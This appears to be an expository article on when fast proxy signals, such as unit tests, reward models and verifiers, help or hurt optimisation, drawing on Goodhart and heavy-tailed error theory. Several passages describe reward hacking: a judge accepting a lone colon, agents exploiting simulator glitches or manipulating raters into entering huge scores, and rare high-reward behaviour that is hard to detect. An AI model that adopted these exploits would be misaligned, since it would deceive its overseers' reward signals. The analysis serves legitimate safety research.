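# When a weakly correlated fast signal is worse than no signal at all

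## What it means for a signal to be worse than none

A fast signal is a measurement that people use in place of a slower, more accurate one. Software teams run automated tests instead of reading every line of a change, and AI developers train models on scores that another model can compute in a fraction of a second. Large-scale selection and training would hardly be possible without such signals. But fast signals contain errors, and a process that searches for high scores can select for those errors as well as for quality, or instead of it. Sometimes the result is worse than if people had never used the signal.

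Choosing among computer programs is a simple case. A language model can write a hundred programs for the same task, more than anyone wants to read, so a developer runs them through a few unit tests (short checks that feed a program an input and compare its output with the expected one) and keeps a program that passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, and ran them on a much more thorough set of tests. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers had passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

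A quick test can accept most wrong programs. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that, on contest problems, a single test case accepted on average 86% of the wrong programs from one small model and 80% of those from another. Ten test cases together still accepted 60% and 51%.

Such a test can still be better than none. Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs are correct, and that the test accepts all of these along with 80% of the wrong ones. Then 84 programs pass, and about 24% of them are correct, compared with the 20% that the developer would get by picking blindly. A program that passes is a better bet than a random one whenever the test accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones (the difference between the two rates is Youden's J). But the developer cannot get past 24% by generating more programs. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that success levels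 off at the share of accepted programs that are correct, however many attempts the model makes.

A checker can easily become harmful, though. Iyengar also analysed an AI agent that fixes real software bugs, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had one attempt per bug, filtering its fixes through the checker cut the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's planning method selected a strict setting of the same checker.

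Wrong programs can also do harm. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, then handing in programs that are correct 24% of the time does a net harm, averaging 0.52 times the value of a correct program for each one handed in. Stroebl and colleagues did this kind of calculation with real model outputs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when they ignored computing time. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. More attempts make the result worse because easy tasks are solved early, and on the hard tasks that remain, a passing program is more often wrong.

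### Value, proxy and error

The true value, V, is what the designer wants, whether or not it is easy to measure. The proxy, U, is the fast signal that the designer optimises instead. The error, X, is the proxy minus the true value, so U = V + X. This notation follows *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). In the programming case, V is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and U is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. X is then +1 for a false positive (a wrong program that passes), −1 for a false negative (a correct program that fails) and 0 otherwise.

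Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The weak test in the example has a correlation of about 0.22 with correctness. But a correlation is always measured over a particular collection of options, and optimisation changes that collection. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) account for this in *Correlated Proxies* by defining a proxy as something that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", an ordinary way of behaving before any optimisation.

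A traffic simulation shows why the qualification matters. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed looks like a sensible proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller to maximise average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so that the highway ran freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation observed under human driving contained almost no information about it. Here and in the programming case, the signal's usefulness depends on how it and the true value move together among the options that optimisation actually reaches.

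### The choice of baseline

The baseline for "worse than no signal" is the true value that people would have obtained without the proxy. This baseline can be defined in several ways, and whether a signal counts as worse than none depends on which definition is used.

One baseline is the starting model, before anyone trains it on the proxy or filters its output. Another is a random pick from the available options. If all the options come from one model, the two are equivalent on average, because a random choice among a hundred outputs is just an ordinary output. They differ when the options come from several sources or when training has already changed the model. The most demanding baseline is the slower check that people would otherwise have used.

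A signal can improve on the starting model and still do worse than the slower check. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides data for this comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, with automated tests to grade each proposed fix. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review fixes by AI models. The maintainers re-approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, so METR scaled its results to that figure to account for their inconsistency. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

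In an example with round numbers close to these, 50 of 100 fixes pass the tests, 25 of those 50 are acceptable, and none of the failing fixes are. The last assumption is only slightly too harsh, since in a small sample METR found an acceptable fix among the failures for one issue out of 27. If a project merged fixes at random, 25% of them would be acceptable. If it merged only those that passed, 50% would be, so the tests double the acceptable share. But if the project had been relying on its maintainers and let the tests decide instead, it would merge 25 bad fixes that the maintainers would have stopped.

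Whether the tests leave a project worse off depends on whether maintainers would otherwise have reviewed the work. Maintainers have little time, and a project with no reviewers can compare the tests only with the weaker baselines. METR does not claim that the tests are a bad signal, and none of this shows that they are. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

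### How systems optimise a proxy

The experiments in this field apply pressure to a proxy in a few standard ways.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model. The model produces n outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy is a pass/fail test, many outputs tie, and the system keeps one that passes. The method can find a good output only if the pool contains one and the proxy can distinguish it from the others. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports results for choosing among 500 candidate programs with automatically generated tests. On one hard benchmark, the pool contained at least one correct program for 43% of the tasks, but the selection method picked a correct one on only 26%.

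Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) outlines three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and using it costs far less than asking them.

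Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. The verifier can be a test suite, a program that compares the answer with a key, or sometimes a judging model. The usual training method scores answers relative to a group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to one question and two pass. Those two score above the group's average and the other six below it, and training makes answers like the two more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers* that this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

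The KL penalty is a brake on such training. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. If an output x has probability P(x) under the new model and Q(x) under the old one, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two models are identical. Developers subtract a multiple of it from the proxy, so that training maximises

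E[U] − β · KL

where E[U] is the average proxy score. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, among outputs for which the designer had some reason to trust the proxy.

KL divergence is also used to measure optimisation strength, or how hard a process selects or trains for a high proxy score. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats when choosing among 1,000 outputs and about 10 when choosing among 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats divergence as a budget K and finds that performance grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. By that result, once K exceeds log M, raising it further does not improve performance without more comparisons. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning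 uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL values cannot be compared directly between the two methods.

### Disappointment, no gain and loss

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers three quite different outcomes.

The mildest problem is a gain smaller than the proxy score suggests. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution around zero, and the error has three times the variance of the value. Then an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 1. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the signal is well worth using if nothing better is available.

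The gain can also return to zero, when some selection helps but harder selection brings the true value back down to that of a random pick. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyzes a case of this kind, in which nearly all the selection pressure eventually goes into finding large errors. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy score grows without limit but the true value ends no higher than the starting model's. Despite the name, the only loss relative to the starting model is the effort spent.

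An actual loss is a true value below the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for this, with the base policy as the baseline. In their traffic simulation, ordinary driving had a true score of −2.28 (in thousands, where closer to zero is better), and the controller that maximised average speed scored −57.38. With a well-chosen KL penalty, the same proxy produced −1.33, better than ordinary driving. If the proxy's error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high proxy score is on average never worse than picking at random, a result that *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets as an exercise. But selection can do worse than random if the error depends on the true value, even when the evaluator's ratings are unbiased.

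A proxy is worse than no signal only if optimising for it leaves the true score below where it began. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true score rises at first and later falls as optimisation continues. A fall from the peak is a good reason to stop earlier, but people often mistake it for a net loss.

### Four conditions

Four conditions might turn a useful signal into one that is worse than none:

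- Heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Hard selection may then turn up freak errors instead of good options.
- Exploitable error, meaning a repeatable false positive that a model can learn to trigger, as opposed to a random slip. Gupta and Joshi cite judging models that approve an answer consisting of a single colon. A model in training that happens on the colon can collect the reward on every question.
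- Rising optimisation strength. A proxy that is good enough for choosing among four options may not be good enough for choosing among 60,000, or for months of training.
- Displacement, the loss of slower checks because a fast one appears to have done their work. This can happen with no change in the model and no change in the signal's accuracy, if maintainers see that the tests have passed and stop reading the code.

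## Theory: when a weak signal helps

A signal can be very inaccurate and still be worth having. Someone who can look at free evidence before deciding, and who weighs it correctly, expects to do at least as well as someone who decides without it. I. J. Good proved this basic result in decision theory in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

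Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on a horse that has a 40% chance of winning. Without further information, the best decision is not to bet, which yields nothing. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 55% of the time after that forecast and 25% of the time after the opposite one. Someone who bets only when the tipster forecasts a win makes an average of 10 cents per bet, or 5 cents per race. If the horse instead won 45% and 35% of the time, neither forecast would justify a bet, and a bettor who knew this would ignore the tip and lose nothing.

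The proof is short. Let W(a, s) be the probability of receiving signal s multiplied by the expected payoff of act a when the signal is s. Someone who sees the signal can choose a different act for each s, and someone who does not see it must choose one act for all of them:

Σₛ maxₐ W(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ W(a, s)

The left side is at least as large as the right, because the single act chosen on the right is also available on the left for every s. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best for every value of the signal.

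David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s extended the comparison to pairs of signals. If one signal is a copy of another with added noise unrelated to the truth, nobody who uses each correctly expects to do better with the noisy copy. A weak signal is therefore worth less than a strong one, but not less than no signal, which is equivalent to a signal that is all noise.

Good's theorem depends on assumptions that fast signals can break:

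- Looking costs nothing, and this includes time and lost opportunities. A fast check that leads people to drop a slower one has a cost of this kind.
- Looking does not change the thing that the signal is about. Training a model on a checker's verdicts changes the outputs that the checker has to judge.
- The decision maker weighs the signal correctly. In the 45% case, a bettor who treated every forecast of a win as certain would lose 10 cents per bet.
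- The decision maker is free to ignore the signal. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring output is not.

The theorem itself is also disputed. Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. The glance only narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so an even number seems more likely. The glance favours the wrong answer wherever the hand is, so someone who bets on odd or even after looking will lose. The example works only if people cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave them, and that assumption is controversial. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

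### Errors that are independent of the true value

An optimiser that keeps whatever scores highest does not weigh evidence, so Good's theorem does not apply to it. But if the error X is independent of the true value V, this selection still does no harm on average.

Let p(v) be the chance that an option with true value v scores above some threshold t. Since U = V + X, the option passes when X is greater than t − v. A higher v lowers that bar, and the distribution of X is the same for every v, so p(v) never falls as v rises. The average true value of the options that pass is

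E[V | U > t] = E[V · p(V)] / E[p(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, p(V)) / E[p(V)]

The covariance here cannot be negative. If we draw two options independently, with values V and V′, the better one is at least as likely to pass. The product (V − V′)(p(V) − p(V′)) is therefore never negative, and its average is twice the covariance. So selection cannot lower the average below E[V], however noisy the proxy is. The same argument applies to best-of-n, because an option's chance of being the top scorer also rises with its score.

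The proof uses independence only to show that better options are more likely to pass. This is useful because the errors of a pass/fail test always depend on the truth, since only a wrong program can be a false positive. For the weak test in the previous section, the covariance between passing and being correct is the share of correct programs times the share of wrong ones times Youden's J, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing by the pass rate of 0.84 gives 0.038, which is the increase in the share of correct programs from 20% before the test to about 24% among those that pass.

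Whether better options are more likely to pass is an empirical question, and independence is a strong assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that elaborate plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, although it notes that some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. A reviewer of the post objected more strongly, arguing that smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. This kind of error depends on which options the search reaches, so it does not behave like random noise.

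The proof also leaves the size of the gain open, and with a heavy-tailed error it can shrink back to zero.

### A correlation of 0.1

Suppose the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with a correlation of 0.1. If the proxy is the true value plus independent error, the error's variance is 99 times that of the true value. The average true value rises linearly with the proxy score, so an option that scores u standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, 0.1u standard deviations above average in true value.

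The highest of 100 independent normal scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.1 with true value, picking the highest gains 0.1 × 2.51, or about 0.25 standard deviations of true value. This raises the expected pick from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th, but the chosen option is still worse than average about 40% of the time. The gain grows slowly with more options, reaching 0.32 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000.

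Picking the better of two options with a slower but fully accurate check gains 0.56 standard deviations. The weak proxy would need tens of millions of options to match that. A developer who has time to read two outputs carefully should do that rather than score a hundred with this proxy. The proxy is still worth using when there is no time to read any.

The error does not completely dominate high scores in this example because the tails of a normal distribution thin out so fast. Of the options at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are above 5. Very high scores therefore tend to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, in proportion to their variances, because an extreme value of either alone is much rarer. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes such a proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed", but warns that most real quantities have heavier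 tails than the normal distribution.

### The optimiser's curse

The winner's score in this example greatly overstates its true value. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the top score among 100 options averages about 25, but the option with that score is worth 0.25. Choosing it is still better than picking at random.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this kind of disappointment. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 1.54. Choosing the option with the highest estimate does no harm here, because every option is worth the same.

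When the options differ, the decision maker is disappointed on average but still does better than picking at random. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment in this case from 0.22 in the original paper to 0.54. Even if every wrong choice were the worst option, the chosen option's average true value would be 0.46, compared with zero for a random pick.

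*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is never negative. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. The difference between its estimate and its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option.

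Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge and choosing the option with the highest resulting expected value. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, this divides every score by 100. The division removes the disappointment but does not change which option ranks first. It does affect the decision when some scores are more reliable than others, or when acting on a score requires giving something up. Someone who gave up one standard deviation of value to adopt the option that scored 25 would end up worse off by 0.75. Ben-Haim's reservation is that the method needs a source for the prior probabilities.

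### The covariance rule

Optimisation can also proceed gradually. Start with a distribution p₀ over options, multiply each option's probability by exp(λU), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and larger values of λ shift more probability towards high scores. The same reweighting solves the KL-penalised training problem in the previous section exactly, with λ = 1/β. The average true value is now

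E_λ[V] = Σ p₀ V exp(λU) / Σ p₀ exp(λU)

and differentiating this fraction with respect to λ gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[UV] − E_λ[U] · E_λ[V] = Cov_λ(U, V)

The subscript means that the averages use the reweighted distribution. At λ = 0 this is the same as the original distribution, so any positive correlation in the original makes a small enough step beneficial.

Harm can occur only at larger λ, if the covariance becomes negative among the options that the reweighting has made common. Because U = V + X, the covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(X, V). It is negative only if the error X falls as the true value V rises, strongly enough to outweigh Var(V). Even then, the true value drops below the baseline only after the losses exceed the earlier gains, which can happen when errors are concentrated on bad options. With normal distributions, the covariance is the same at every λ, so the true value keeps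 rising at a constant rate as λ increases.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar derivative to argue that the curve has at most one turning point under best-of-n and a related method. Optimisation would then always help, always hurt, or help up to a single "sweet spot". This cannot be true of every proxy, though, because the curve can rise, fall and rise again if the true value is high at fairly high scores, low at higher ones and high again at the very top.

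The covariance rule concerns small steps, and ordinary selection can be too large a step for correlation alone to settle the outcome. A bound by Laidlaw and colleagues makes it possible to check. Let G_U and G_V be the gains in proxy and true value over the base policy, each in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old distribution. Then

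G_V ≥ (G_U − √((1 − r²) · D)) / r

The square root of D is never smaller than G_U, so with r = 0.1 the bound guarantees an improvement only if √D is within about 0.5% of G_U. Best-of-100 on normally distributed scores is far outside that range, with G_U = 2.51 and √D ≈ 7.0. Even for best-of-two, the bound guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above about 0.21. The gain of 0.25 standard deviations in the earlier example therefore depended on the bell-curve shape as well as on the correlation.

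### Training on successes

Many developers improve a model by training it to imitate its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this procedure cannot lower the success rate if the success labels are accurate and the imitation is exact. But the improvement can be very small. If a model chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of training raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

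Russo also covers labels that come from a proxy. For a single decision, let A be the amount by which an action raises the chance of true success above the average, and let Ã be the same quantity for the proxy. Training on proxy successes multiplies each action's probability by 1 + Ã/P̃, where P̃ is the proxy's pass rate, so the true gain is

Cov(A, Ã) / P̃

The same calculation gave the rise from 20% to 24% with the weak programming test. It is exact for a full round, not only for a small step, because each action's new probability is proportional to its chance of passing rather than growing exponentially with its score. But the next round starts from a changed distribution, and the covariance has to be positive there too.

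Proposition 7.1 of Russo's paper compares this with the gain from the true label:

gain from proxy / gain from true label = √(Ĩ/I) · Corr(A, Ã)

Here I measures how much the choice of action matters. It is the standard deviation of the chance of success across actions, divided by the mean chance and then squared. Ĩ is the same quantity for the proxy. The correlation determines whether the proxy helps or hurts, but an imperfect proxy can outperform the true label if it separates the actions more sharply.

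Russo's example of 100 slot machines shows both outcomes. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, with most payouts near 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. The proxy counts a play as a success if the payout exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable machine passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile machine about 30%, so training moves towards the reliable machine faster than it would with a faithful label. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so training favours the volatile machines and average payouts fall.

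### Reward errors that help

The results so far treat an error as something that a proxy has to overcome. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors speed up training. They study policy gradient, the standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that raises average reward fastest. In their simplest setting, the number that sets an output's probability (its logit) grows at a rate equal to

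current probability × (reward − average reward)

Outputs that are already common therefore have the most influence, so the true value changes at a rate given by a sum much like the covariance, except that each output is weighted by the square of its probability.

Shang and colleagues call an error harmful if it gives a bad output a higher reward than the best one. Many other errors are benign. If an output's wrong reward is still below the model's average reward, training generally does not make that output more likely, so the error does little damage unless the output is actually the best one. Errors on outputs that are very rare at the start of training also have little effect, although this guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training.

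The beneficial errors are in the rewards for outputs of middling quality. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the model initially produces the middling output much more often than the best one. Training on the true reward first raises the probability of the middling output and makes the best one even rarer. Once nearly all the probability is on one output, the adjustments become tiny and training stalls. If the reward wrongly gives the middling output −1, training favors the best one from the start.

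The delay that this error avoids grows without bound as the best output's initial probability, q, shrinks. But the proof guarantees only a modest relative advantage, since escaping the middling output takes time of order at least q^(−14/13) and the direct route takes at most order q^(−1). The error also slows the rise in true value at first, because it lowers the probability of an output that is better than average. It would therefore look like a flaw if judged only by its effect on the next small step.

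The same mechanism can make partial credit counterproductive. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to meet either requirement at the start, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded. The all-or-nothing reward gives a model nothing to learn from if it almost never meets both requirements.

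These results suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, and Shang and colleagues tested this. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a better answer above worse ones. Their improved measure ignores ranking mistakes in which all the worse answers score below the language model's average, since training is unlikely to make those answers more probable. It typically predicted the gain in true reward better than the usual measure did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

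## Theory: heavy-tailed errors bring the gain back to zero

Even when a proxy's error is independent of the true value, harder selection can raise the true value of the selected item at first and then bring it back down to that of a random pick. Whether this happens depends mainly on how common extreme errors are.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a high value x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve:

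e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

Height has a light tail and wealth a heavy one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person but many people are more than a thousand times as rich. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post, gives further examples from finance, hydrology and robot sensors. It also suggests how an AI system's reward could become heavy-tailed. An agent might exploit a glitch in a physics simulation that produces values thousands of times greater than normal, or manipulate a human rater into typing an enormous number when the rating scale has no limit.

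Some of the theorems need a slightly stronger property. X is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

Two draws have two chances to exceed x, so a limit of 2 means that when the sum is very large, it is almost always because one draw is very large by itself. For example, if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it, whereas if their heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a 2023 appendix of proofs, lists log-normal distributions, power laws and distributions with tails that shrink like exp(−x^a) for a between 0 and 1 among the subexponential distributions.

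### One extreme error is enough

A high score can come from a high true value, a large error or some of each. Suppose that value and error both have a probability density that falls off like exp(−√x), and that an option needs a score of 100. An error of 100 with a value of 0 has a relative density of e^(−10). A value of 50 with an error of 50 has a relative density of about e^(−14.1), which is about 60 times lower. With normal distributions the order is reversed. For a score of 10, an even split has a relative density of e^(−25), and a single extreme has e^(−50). So when the tails are heavy, a high score most likely comes from a single extreme, in either the value or the error. If errors have the heavier tail, that extreme is nearly always an error.

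In a simple example, half of all options have a true value of 10 and half have a true value of 0, and the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x of at least 1. A good option passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − 10, and a bad one passes if its error exceeds t.

| Threshold | Share of options that pass | Average true value of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5.00 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 | 9.99 |
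| 20 | 1 in 1,800 | 8.89 |
| 100 | 1 in 840,000 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 985 million | 5.08 |

At a threshold of 11, the good options' head start of 10 almost entirely determines which options pass. At 1,000 it makes almost no difference, because an error above 990 is hardly more common than an error above 1,000. The gain declines only under very strong selection, though, and someone choosing among a thousand options with this proxy would lose little of it.

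If the error were exponential instead of power-law, the head start would multiply an option's chance of passing by the same factor at every high threshold, so the average true value would level off. With a normal error, the factor would keep growing as the threshold rose.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results, which first appeared in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its appendix. Theorem 5 of their paper assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that for some p > 1,

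t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as the threshold t rises, and selection ends up gaining nothing.

The proof divides the passing options by their true value. Options with an ordinary true value need an error close to t. The error's tail is almost flat over that small range, so passing hardly depends on V, and these options have the same average value as before selection. Options with an extremely low V are rare and need an even larger error. Options with a moderately high V also need a moderately large error, and a subexponential error makes that combination rare. Options can also pass on their true value alone. These make up about P(V > t) / P(X > t) of those that pass and are worth at least t each, so they contribute roughly t · P(V > t) / P(X > t) to the average. The tail of V must therefore be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Otherwise, a few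 options of enormous true value could keep the average up even though errors produced most of the high scores.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. A normal error satisfies the condition on X, but an exponential one does not.

### Falling from the peak

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a related result by studying the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers. It calls Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to zero and strong when it becomes negative. For a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, an exponential error gives the weak form, and the average true value rises to a plateau. A power-law error gives the strong form, and the average rises and then drops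 sharply.

The correlation is negative because a power-law error that exceeds a high level overshoots it, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. A bad option needs a larger error to pass, so it overshoots by more. In the table's example, the bad options that pass a threshold of 100 have an average score of 150, and the good ones average 145. Raising the threshold further therefore removes good options faster than bad ones.

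In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for the power-law case, the average true value falls from its peak to the value it had with no optimisation. They describe such optimisation as harmful to the goal, but the harm in this plot is the loss of the earlier gain. They also derive a rough warning that, with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half of options may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selection may start to lose some of its gain at these limits, but a person who goes past them can still be well ahead of a random pick.

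For a log-normal error, their numerical calculations suggested that the average rises, falls and then rises again, although they doubted that the computation was reliable. Even if the second rise is real, Theorem 5 implies that the average must eventually return to its starting point, because a log-normal error is subexponential and the true value is bounded here.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

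The KL divergence depends on both how often a model behaves differently and how unusual the new behaviour is. A heavy-tailed error lets very rare changes in behaviour raise the proxy score enormously.

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues states that any heavy-tailed distribution can be altered to have a mean as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To raise the mean by about c, move a probability of c/t to values above t. The KL cost is at most about

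(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t rises.

For the error with tail x⁻³, values above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. Raising their probability to 0.01 adds about 15 to the mean, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of about 0.15 nats. Values above 1,000,000 average 1,500,000, so raising their probability to only 0.00001 also adds about 15, but the divergence is about 0.0003 nats, 500 times smaller. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, raising the probability of values above 1,000 to 0.01 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

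Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which is possible because a model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. In principle, a model could therefore behave like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000 and still get an extremely high average reward.

The true value gains nothing from such a change. By Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under the starting distribution, a small KL divergence from that distribution can raise its mean only by an amount that shrinks to zero with the divergence. So if V is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true value no higher than the starting model's. The first three theorems don't require V and X to be independent.

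Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then makes the true value grow without limit. This follows from the reweighting rule in the previous section, whose factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The true value is therefore the same as if the developer had optimised V itself with the same β, although the error adds to the KL divergence. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. The average is always infinite for a heavy-tailed error, and it becomes infinite for an exponential error once β is small enough, so the theorem strictly needs tails thinner than any exponential.

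### Back to the baseline, not below it

In the unfavourable results above, the true value falls back to the baseline (the starting model or a random pick) but not below it. For threshold selection, independence guarantees this. The KL theorems do not assume independence, but if V has light tails in both directions, a vanishing KL divergence cannot raise or lower its average much.

If very bad outcomes are also heavy-tailed, that protection is gone. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that the true value could then fall to minus infinity at almost no KL cost, by the same construction that inflates the proxy. In the discussion that followed, a reader concluded that when both value and error are heavy-tailed, the theory can justify almost any outcome. The reply was that indeed nothing follows without an assumption about how value and error are related, but that errors probably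 have the heavier tail in practice, because agents that exploit flawed rewards often reach very high scores.

Another reader doubted that such rare behaviour could stay hidden, because a few outputs with rewards large enough to reshape the model should stand out in the training records. The post had called the problem "impossible" to detect by watching the model. Its author changed this to "difficult" but remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards are harder to inspect.

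### Do reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal. The Starling scores were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. When Starling scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to a reward model's training data, the scores looked roughly normal.

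Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama and would raise its average reward by only about 0.02. With heavy tails, a tiny KL divergence would be enough to gain a huge reward. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they measured the proxy U, not the error. Light tails in U make heavy-tailed errors unlikely but do not rule them out, since a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error could cancel.

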